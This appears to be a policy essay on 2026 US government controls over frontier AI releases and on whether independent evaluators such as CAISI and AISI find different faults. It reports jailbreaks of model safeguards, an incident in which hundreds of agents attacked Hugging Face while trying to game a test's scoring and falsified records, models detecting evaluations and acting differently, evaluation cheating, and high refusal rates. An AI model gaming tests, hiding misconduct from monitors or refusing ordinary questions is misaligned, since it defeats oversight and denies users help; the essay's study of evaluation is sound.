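Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of organisations for defensive security work.

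Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter contained no specific details of the concern, and the government had provided only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards.

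The government did give a general reason. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the administration also cited possible misuse by military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

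The fullest account of what prompted the order comes from Anthropic, the company it targeted. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

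Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations, more than 100 according to Bove, use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day.

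The controls ended in exchange for commitments from Anthropic. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside their evaluators, and computing power for government tests.

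### GPT-5.6 and the power of a request

The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* cites one unnamed source, who said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. The source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of government to have tested and approved it.

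When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it confirmed that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that it had shared their participation with the government. It objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 partners and that the government had to approve each customer, a requirement OpenAI had not expected.

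The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The delay was short, but OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its two best models, and it treated the same government's request much like a legal veto.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

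The order's 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would come in to discuss it (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

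The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things the public didn't know. Coverage matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government can have a company switch off a model on the company's own servers, as the US government did with Fable, but nobody can recall a model from thousands of private computers. If the framework excludes open-weight models, it misses the releases that are hardest to reverse, and a developer could escape review by publishing its model openly. Even if it covers them, it wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest ones.

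### Keeping models from the British testers

*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that by 9 September Anthropic had declined to give its latest model to AISI, which raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI. A likely explanation came two weeks later, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

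Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg and that Anthropic had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. When Anthropic announced the model, it said only that a set of American organisations had access and that it was working with the government to widen access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

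The American official said the government wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that AISI and the US government both tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested or it had exceptions.

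On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters' account, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), includes no explanation for the change and no confirmation from the White House or the companies. The administration was adding another control while loosening this one. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents.

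### The government's case

The danger was real. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable was the same model with safeguards. When officials learned of a way around some of those safeguards, they couldn't know within a few hours how extensive the bypass was. Their position was a little like that of the countries that grounded the 737 MAX before anyone had explained the crashes, though here nobody had been hurt.

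Speed is also a good argument for the Commerce Department's action, which came three days after the launch. Congress had passed no law for blocking a model, and the EU's AI Office could not enforce its rules until August. A government that waited for a proper statute could not have responded in June.

There is also a reasonable case for securing American systems first. The same model can help a hospital find flaws in its software or help a criminal exploit them, so it matters who gets access first. The executive order also calls for officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, and to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate repairs. Each extra holder of an unreleased model adds some risk of a leak before those repairs are done.

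Developers already stage their releases for the same reason. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations before it released a similar model publicly, and OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving different users different levels of access. Even the Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

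### Critics who agree on little else

Adam Conner, who wrote both the Center for American Progress article and the list of open questions, calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. Conner mainly fears abuse. Without public rules, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. Conner would keep the power but limit it. The article asks Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

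The libertarian Cato Institute dislikes approval regimes of any kind, but Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argues that this one may be worse than an FDA for AI. A statutory regulator has to give public reasons, let companies and scientists challenge them, and stay within the powers Congress gave it. Anthropic instead had to negotiate privately to get its models back. Londoño points out that outsiders don't know what made these models too dangerous to release, or what later made them safe enough. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, also describes the order as an involuntary approval regime in practice.

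The Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute, is more concerned about whether the agencies are competent. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA had been through a purge of its leadership, and the Treasury knows about threats to banks but not much about AI. The institute also asks what happens if the 30 days run out before the tests are finished, or if the testers and the developer disagree. Formally, the developer can go ahead in either case, but few would risk it after what happened in June.

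Louise Marie Hurel, writing for the British think tank RUSI, notes that the EU can also demand access to a model, but under a published law, whereas the American threshold is classified. She warns that a developer negotiating alone with Washington is easier to pressure than one that can point to a shared standard. She also expects other countries to respond by building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Reviewers in Washington would then see a smaller share of the world's AI models.

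Several critics suspect that Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon influenced the export controls. In February the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models. Courts have since reached different conclusions about that label and a parallel one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Allies of the administration denied that the dispute was connected to the export controls. There is some evidence for their view, because two weeks after the controls the government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a model of similar power. But OpenAI got a phased launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product already on sale.

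### Whether the gate caught a danger

The public record contains no clear case of the US government catching a danger that others had missed. Amazon's researchers found the bypass in Fable, but it wasn't a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of dangerous behaviour. US officials, AISI and private testers had all tested the safeguards before launch and found no universal jailbreak.

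If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the export controls were close to a false block, because anyone who wanted Fable's help could have got it from models that stayed on sale. The company says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake, and no government report confirms or disputes its findings. The new classifier closed a gap and somewhat inconvenienced ordinary programmers, but a developer could have added it without taking the model away from everybody for 19 days.

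The evidence on GPT-5.6 is weaker still. The administration delayed the broad launch, ran or reviewed more tests and then agreed to it. It may have found a serious fault that OpenAI quietly fixed, or it may have found nothing. Outsiders can't tell from such a review whether the gatekeeper does its job well. Landau had this worry about an organisation with nothing to compare itself against.

The executive order deals only with finished models that are about to be released, so it didn't cover the year's most alarming incidents, the break-ins during developers' own tests.

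### What other reviewers lost

The directive of 12 June applied to all foreign nationals, so on its face it covered AISI's staff and the foreign employees of private evaluators. For more than two weeks, people who might have checked Amazon's report by testing the model could not lawfully access it. In September, AISI also lost the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

An American review that comes first does some harm even if AISI gets the model afterwards. AISI would have less time before launch, and any warning it gave would come after the developer and the US government had agreed on terms. If the American results were classified, AISI couldn't build on them or explain why its own differed.

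A gatekeeper that developers are afraid to offend can therefore decide whether anyone else examines a model. The White House only had to ask two companies. It needed no legal power over AISI, which had no right of access if the companies refused.

Anthropic offered to contribute evaluations and tools that government officials could use across the industry. These would help an understaffed tester, but over time they would probably lead it to make more of the same mistakes as Anthropic.

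### Faults of a single gatekeeper and faults of a secret one

Much of this came from having no statute and no published rules, rather than from having one gatekeeper. In some ways there was more than one gatekeeper. The NSA set the threshold, the Commerce Department issued the directive, two White House offices made the request to OpenAI, and Lutnick wanted every relevant agency to approve. The system had the bargaining power that supporters of a single gatekeeper want, but little of the accountability, because outsiders could not tell which official had made each decision or on what evidence.

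The table separates the problems that a law could fix from those that a second body with a veto could fix.

| Problem in 2026 | Would a law with published rules help? | Would a second gatekeeper help? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers didn't know the standard | Yes | No, they would have to guess two standards |
| Outsiders couldn't check the grounds | Yes, if officials had to publish reasons | Only if it published its own findings |
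| Fable lost access over something weaker models could do | Partly, through a quick appeal | No, its approval couldn't lift the first body's block |
| Companies feared retaliation | Partly, through the courts | No, it could become another means of retaliation |
| The tests concentrated on cyber dangers | Only if the law named other dangers | Yes, if it tested for those |
| AISI lost early access | Only if the law protected that access | Only if it could compel access itself |

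Courts would probably have stopped the administration from openly requiring permits, since the order cites no statute that would allow it, as Just Security argues. An informal request is much harder to challenge. A law would give companies something definite to appeal against, though after *Trump v. Slaughter* it probably couldn't stop a president from replacing the official who decides.

Published rules would also need a measure of how severe a jailbreak is, which the industry didn't have in June. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. A regulator shouldn't simply adopt a scale that the regulated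 companies wrote, but even an imperfect public scale would have given both sides more than a verbal description to argue about.

A second examiner with access to Fable and the freedom to publish could have been much more useful to its users than a second gatekeeper. AISI had worked on Fable's safeguards before the launch, so it could probably have compared Amazon's results with those of weaker models within days. That would have provided an independent check on both Anthropic's and the Commerce Department's positions.

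## Whether AI evaluators find different things

A second examiner such as AISI is worth having only if it finds faults that the first one misses. Government institutes, private evaluators and rival developers have tested many of the same models. Their results are good evidence that outsiders find faults a developer has missed, but much weaker evidence that two outsiders find different faults from each other.

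### What CAISI and AISI found in 2025

In 2025 US CAISI and UK AISI both worked with OpenAI, but on different problems. CAISI looked for security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new ones, which could have let a skilled attacker take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the vulnerabilities harmless, then found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

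AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports from May to August. OpenAI responded by changing product settings, enforcement and classifier training. AISI then attacked the improved version, and they repeated the process. By the end, AISI thought that an attacker would need sophisticated techniques and would set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably ban the account before the attack succeeded. OpenAI's other testers spent more than 5,000 hours on its biological safeguards, so AISI's reports are fairly good evidence that another team can still find problems after a lot of testing.

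CAISI and AISI found different faults at OpenAI largely because they tested different things. We can't tell whether CAISI would have found AISI's faults if it had tested the same safeguards. One agency with a security team and a biology team might have done equally well.

Their work with Anthropic comes closer to a comparison, because both institutes tested the same classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several ways around the classifiers, one of which led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing a single vulnerability. However, Anthropic credits the discoveries to government testers without saying which institute made which. CAISI (2025) described its evaluations as completed in partnership with AISI, so the two may not have worked separately.

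Separate lists of faults from each evaluator would make it possible to estimate how many faults they have all missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then counting the marked ones in a second catch. Software inspectors have borrowed the method to estimate how many faults they have missed. Suppose one institute finds 20 faults in a safeguard, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second institute has found half of the first one's faults. If it finds other faults at the same rate, its 15 are half of the total, so there are about 30. The two have found 25 between them, which leaves about five that neither has found. This estimate is better than none, but it is too low if both institutes find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones.

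### Rival developers test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). But OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily than its o3 did.

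OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed their developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but gave more made-up answers.

Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models mostly confirmed what OpenAI already knew. OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities, though some of Anthropic's tests covered situations that its own did not emphasise, such as whistleblowing. This overlap is roughly what one would expect from two companies that hire similar people and read the same research.

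The exchange also showed a limit of reusing tests. Some of OpenAI's test conversations came from people who had searched for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude word for word. Claude did well on them, but OpenAI acknowledged that Claude may have other weaknesses that nobody had searched for. A standard set of attacks will generally make a model look safer than it is if the attacks were developed against other models.

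### METR and the Hugging Face break-in

The clearest case of outsiders adding to a developer's account is the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Early accounts described only one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored.

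OpenAI was still investigating at the time, so it might have reached similar figures alone. But the outsiders asked for data that OpenAI had not initially provided. They had planned a two-day visit and began with about 285 records of agents' activity. On their third visit they received a fuller set of 1,196, and they substantially revised their report as they learned more. A reviewer who had to finish after two days would have published a less accurate report without knowing it.

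OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. METR has argued for investigations that cover such causes, and accepts that a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

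OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, so several outside teams looked at the same incident. More teams would not necessarily have helped, because they all depended on records from OpenAI. About 7 percent of the records that Wijk and colleagues studied contained small passages that the agents had falsified. The falsifications they noticed were obvious tests of the technique, but they could not rule out subtler ones, which another team with the same records could easily have missed too.

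In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, further evidence that developers benefit from outside checks.

### Two institutes on the same models

Four comparisons from 2026 show how far CAISI and AISI agree. Three involve Chinese open-weight models, which either institute can test without asking the developer. The first two rows of the table show how many months a model is behind the best closed American models.

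| Model | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | About 4 months behind in hacking ability | 4 months behind on short hacking tasks, nearly 7 on long simulated attacks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind overall | 5 months behind on short hacking tasks, more than 7 on long simulated attacks |
| Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | Mythos better at writing exploits (57% against 41%), GPT-5.5 better at hacking puzzles (71% against 66%) | Both a large jump; Mythos was the first to complete a long simulated attack and GPT-5.5 the second |
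| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Well below the best American models, above GLM-5.2 | Same verdict, in a joint report |

Evaluators' findings match most closely on GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* both found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, because an American agency might want to find that a Chinese model is far behind, and Britain has less reason to.

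But the two institutes could also be wrong in the same direction. UK AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it had not looked for the methods that would get the best performance from each one. CAISI used the developer's recommended settings, which could have the same effect. A criminal group that spent months adapting GLM-5.2 to hacking might get better results than either institute did.

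AISI's report includes long simulated attacks, which CAISI's lacks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 in a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI tested other things, including how easily outsiders could hijack the model and how often it answered sensitive questions about biology. The two reports together are more informative than either one alone, mostly because each institute tested things that the other left out.

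CAISI and AISI disagree less about DeepSeek V4 Pro than their figures suggest, because CAISI's eight-month figure is an average over five fields, including mathematics and science, while AISI tested only hacking. The real disagreement was with DeepSeek, whose own figures showed V4 to be about as good as models released two months earlier.

CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests were private. On a public software test, V4 scored 74 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 79 percent. On PortBench, a private software test that CAISI built, V4 scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. The private test may be harder, but developers can also train on public questions, deliberately or not. If they do, every evaluator that relies on those questions will overestimate the model.

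Even the ranking of two models can depend on the test, as it did for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) discusses the claim that GPT-5.5 equals Mythos on a range of hacking tests. CAISI's results support the claim for puzzles but not for exploits. A gatekeeper with only one of these two tests could reasonably have restricted one model and released the other.

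The British and American governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, issued a single joint verdict on Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) combines AISI's simulated network attack with ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. K3 got to step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The estimate of K3's overall hacking ability came entirely from ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all concern one component of the Chrome browser, so both institutes would have underestimated a model that was unusually good at attacking other software.

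### Why evaluators end up using the same methods

Evaluators may converge even if none of them wants to. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) explains one reason. It studies employers who choose from the same pool of applicants and can rank them with their own staff or with a shared algorithm. The paper proves that even when the algorithm is more accurate than any employer's staff, and every employer therefore prefers it, the employers as a group can hire worse people than if none of them had used it.

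Employers with separate assessors make up for some of each other's mistakes, because one often hires a good applicant whom another has wrongly rejected. If the employers share an algorithm, they all wrongly reject the same applicant.

AI evaluators don't compete to hire models, so only the incentive in the result carries over. An institute that wants to do its own job well will adopt the best available test, and so will the next institute. Two reviewers could therefore become worse as a pair by each adopting the better test, as in the earlier example, without either making a bad decision.

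AI evaluators already share some tools and tests. CAISI runs many of its tests on Inspect, a free software package that AISI wrote. Two of the tests in its GLM-5.2 report, one on science and one on software engineering, came from OpenAI, whose models were also in the comparison. This doesn't mean the results favour OpenAI. If a fault in Inspect made models look weaker than they are, the British and American institutes could both report the same wrong result, and their agreement would make that result more convincing.

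Developers can also create the same gap in every evaluator's evidence by giving them all the same limited access, regardless of who pays the evaluators. CAISI tested the American models with some outer safeguards switched off but never with the models' refusal training removed. The way Kimi K3 was hosted allowed CAISI and AISI to run only some of their hacking tests.

Test results also depend on how much computing power evaluators use. Most evaluators limit how long an AI agent may work on a task. UK AISI found that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears and how fast the best models seem to be improving. If all evaluators adopted the same low limit to save money, they would all underestimate what a patient attacker could do.

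### AI models as graders

Evaluations produce far more answers than people can read, so automated tests often use one language model to grade another, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) notes. CAISI used model graders to decide whether GLM-5.2 had complied with harmful requests. In the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, grading errors partly explained one result that had made Claude look worse than o3.

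Two evaluators could try to avoid sharing such errors by using graders from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues tested whether models from different companies make different mistakes. They examined more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had four options, so models picking wrong answers at random would have matched about a third of the time.

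Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more errors. But the most accurate models made very similar errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The study also found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those related to it.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, measures similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. This matters because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right. If two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly, and their errors are independent, they will agree about 65 percent of the time. The measure is

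(actual agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models actually agree 80 percent of the time, the result is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version also accounts for how confident each model is in each possible answer.

Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This was partly because the more similar models were often more accurate, but the preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In a comparison of 130 models, they also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

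Both studies used mostly exam-style questions and models that are now old, so we can't infer from their figures how often today's graders would both overlook a dangerous answer. The trend is still worrying, because evaluators have more reason to rely on AI graders as models become harder for people to check. In METR's investigation, for example, Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

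### Models that recognise a test

An evaluator with its own questions, software and graders can still get the wrong answer if the model behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models conversations from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Newer models can probably do better.

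Recognising a test is a problem if it changes how the model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were not.

An agent may also be able to work out who is testing it. In April 2026 UK AISI described an experiment in which an agent inside a closed test environment identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of a staff member and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research. AISI had taken some precautions against this. It did not report that the agent then behaved differently, but an agent that knew who was testing it could in principle change its behaviour.

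Models can recognize standard tests more easily because information about them is public. During the Hugging Face incident, the agents read the published paper on their test and planned around the scoring method they thought it described. In July, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. If many institutes use the same scoring method, a model that learns to cheat it will get a false result from each of them.

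### The case for common methods

When evaluators all work differently, their disagreements are also hard to interpret. If one institute reports that a model completes 40 percent of hacking tasks and another reports 60 percent, the second may have found a real danger or may just have given the model more time. The government institutes therefore set up an international network, partly to find out what happens when several of them test the same model.

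The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first exercise in November 2024, using Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. American, British and Singaporean testers examined the model's general knowledge, its ability to stick to a given text, and its performance in several languages. The main lesson was that small differences in method can have a large effect on the results. The testers had to debug their code together before they could interpret the results.

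CAISI's work suggests how large such effects can be. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used Z.ai's instructions for how the model should format its answers. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without them. CAISI also tends to get lower scores than other evaluators on a popular software test, probably because it uses different instructions, supporting software and limits on computing power. Its July report scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points, while the joint report on Kimi K3 two weeks later scored GLM-5.2 at 24 percent. These differences don't necessarily reflect disagreement about the model.

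In February 2025, Singapore and Japan released a report on a second joint testing exercise, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety*. Institutes tested two open models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 translated prompts about crime, privacy and other harms. Safeguards varied between languages, and human checks showed that the reliability of AI graders did too. A single institute working in English would probably have missed both problems. The exercise standardised the method but used testers who knew different languages.

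A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The other participants included Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and South Korea. The group was more interested in how to test agents than in ranking them, so the exercise can't show whether nine institutes catch more dangers than one.

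*Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, Singapore AISI's paper on a later exercise, warned that automated and human graders may disagree because they interpret the task and its context differently. For example, an agent that sends a customer's phone number to a colleague may be doing its job or breaking a rule. A more precise scoring guide would make graders agree more often, but it would also hide a question on which reasonable people differ.

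The network has since moved from experiments to guidance. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. In July 2026 it met in Seoul and produced *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide to best practice. This should help new institutes avoid basic mistakes. But CAISI (2026) had noted with approval that the members' early consensus reflected many of its own efforts, including its draft guidance on automated tests. If the American approach misses something, institutes that follow the guide could miss it too, even if they would otherwise have noticed it.

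### What to standardise and what to vary

Evaluators should standardise the information people need to compare two results. Each report should state the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, how much computing power and how many attempts the model had, and how often people disagreed with the AI grader. Evaluators should also be entitled to the same minimum access, since they can't use different methods if the developer allows only one.

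Institutes also need a few tests in common to check their testing setups. CAISI already does something similar. Before trusting its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, it repeated a public science test and confirmed that its score matched the developer's. If two institutes agree on a shared test but disagree on their own private tests, they can be more confident that the disagreement is about the model. A small set of common tests is enough, and nobody should treat a good score on it as evidence that a model is safe.

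Institutes should keep the tests that decide whether a model is dangerous separate and private. Each institute should also look for its own ways to draw out the model's full capabilities, and at least one should allow far more computing power than usual. AI graders should come from different developers, preferably not the developer of the model being tested, and people should check a sample of the grades. Because the best models make similar mistakes, a second AI grader is a poor substitute for an expert who reads some of the answers.

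In October 2025, Anthropic set a useful precedent by publishing separate reviews, one internal and one by METR, alongside *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which examines the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in the report that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low but not negligible. CAISI and AISI could similarly attach a short statement from each institute to their joint reports, listing the faults that institute found before it saw the other's findings. If the lists were nearly identical year after year, one of the institutes should change its methods or test for something else.
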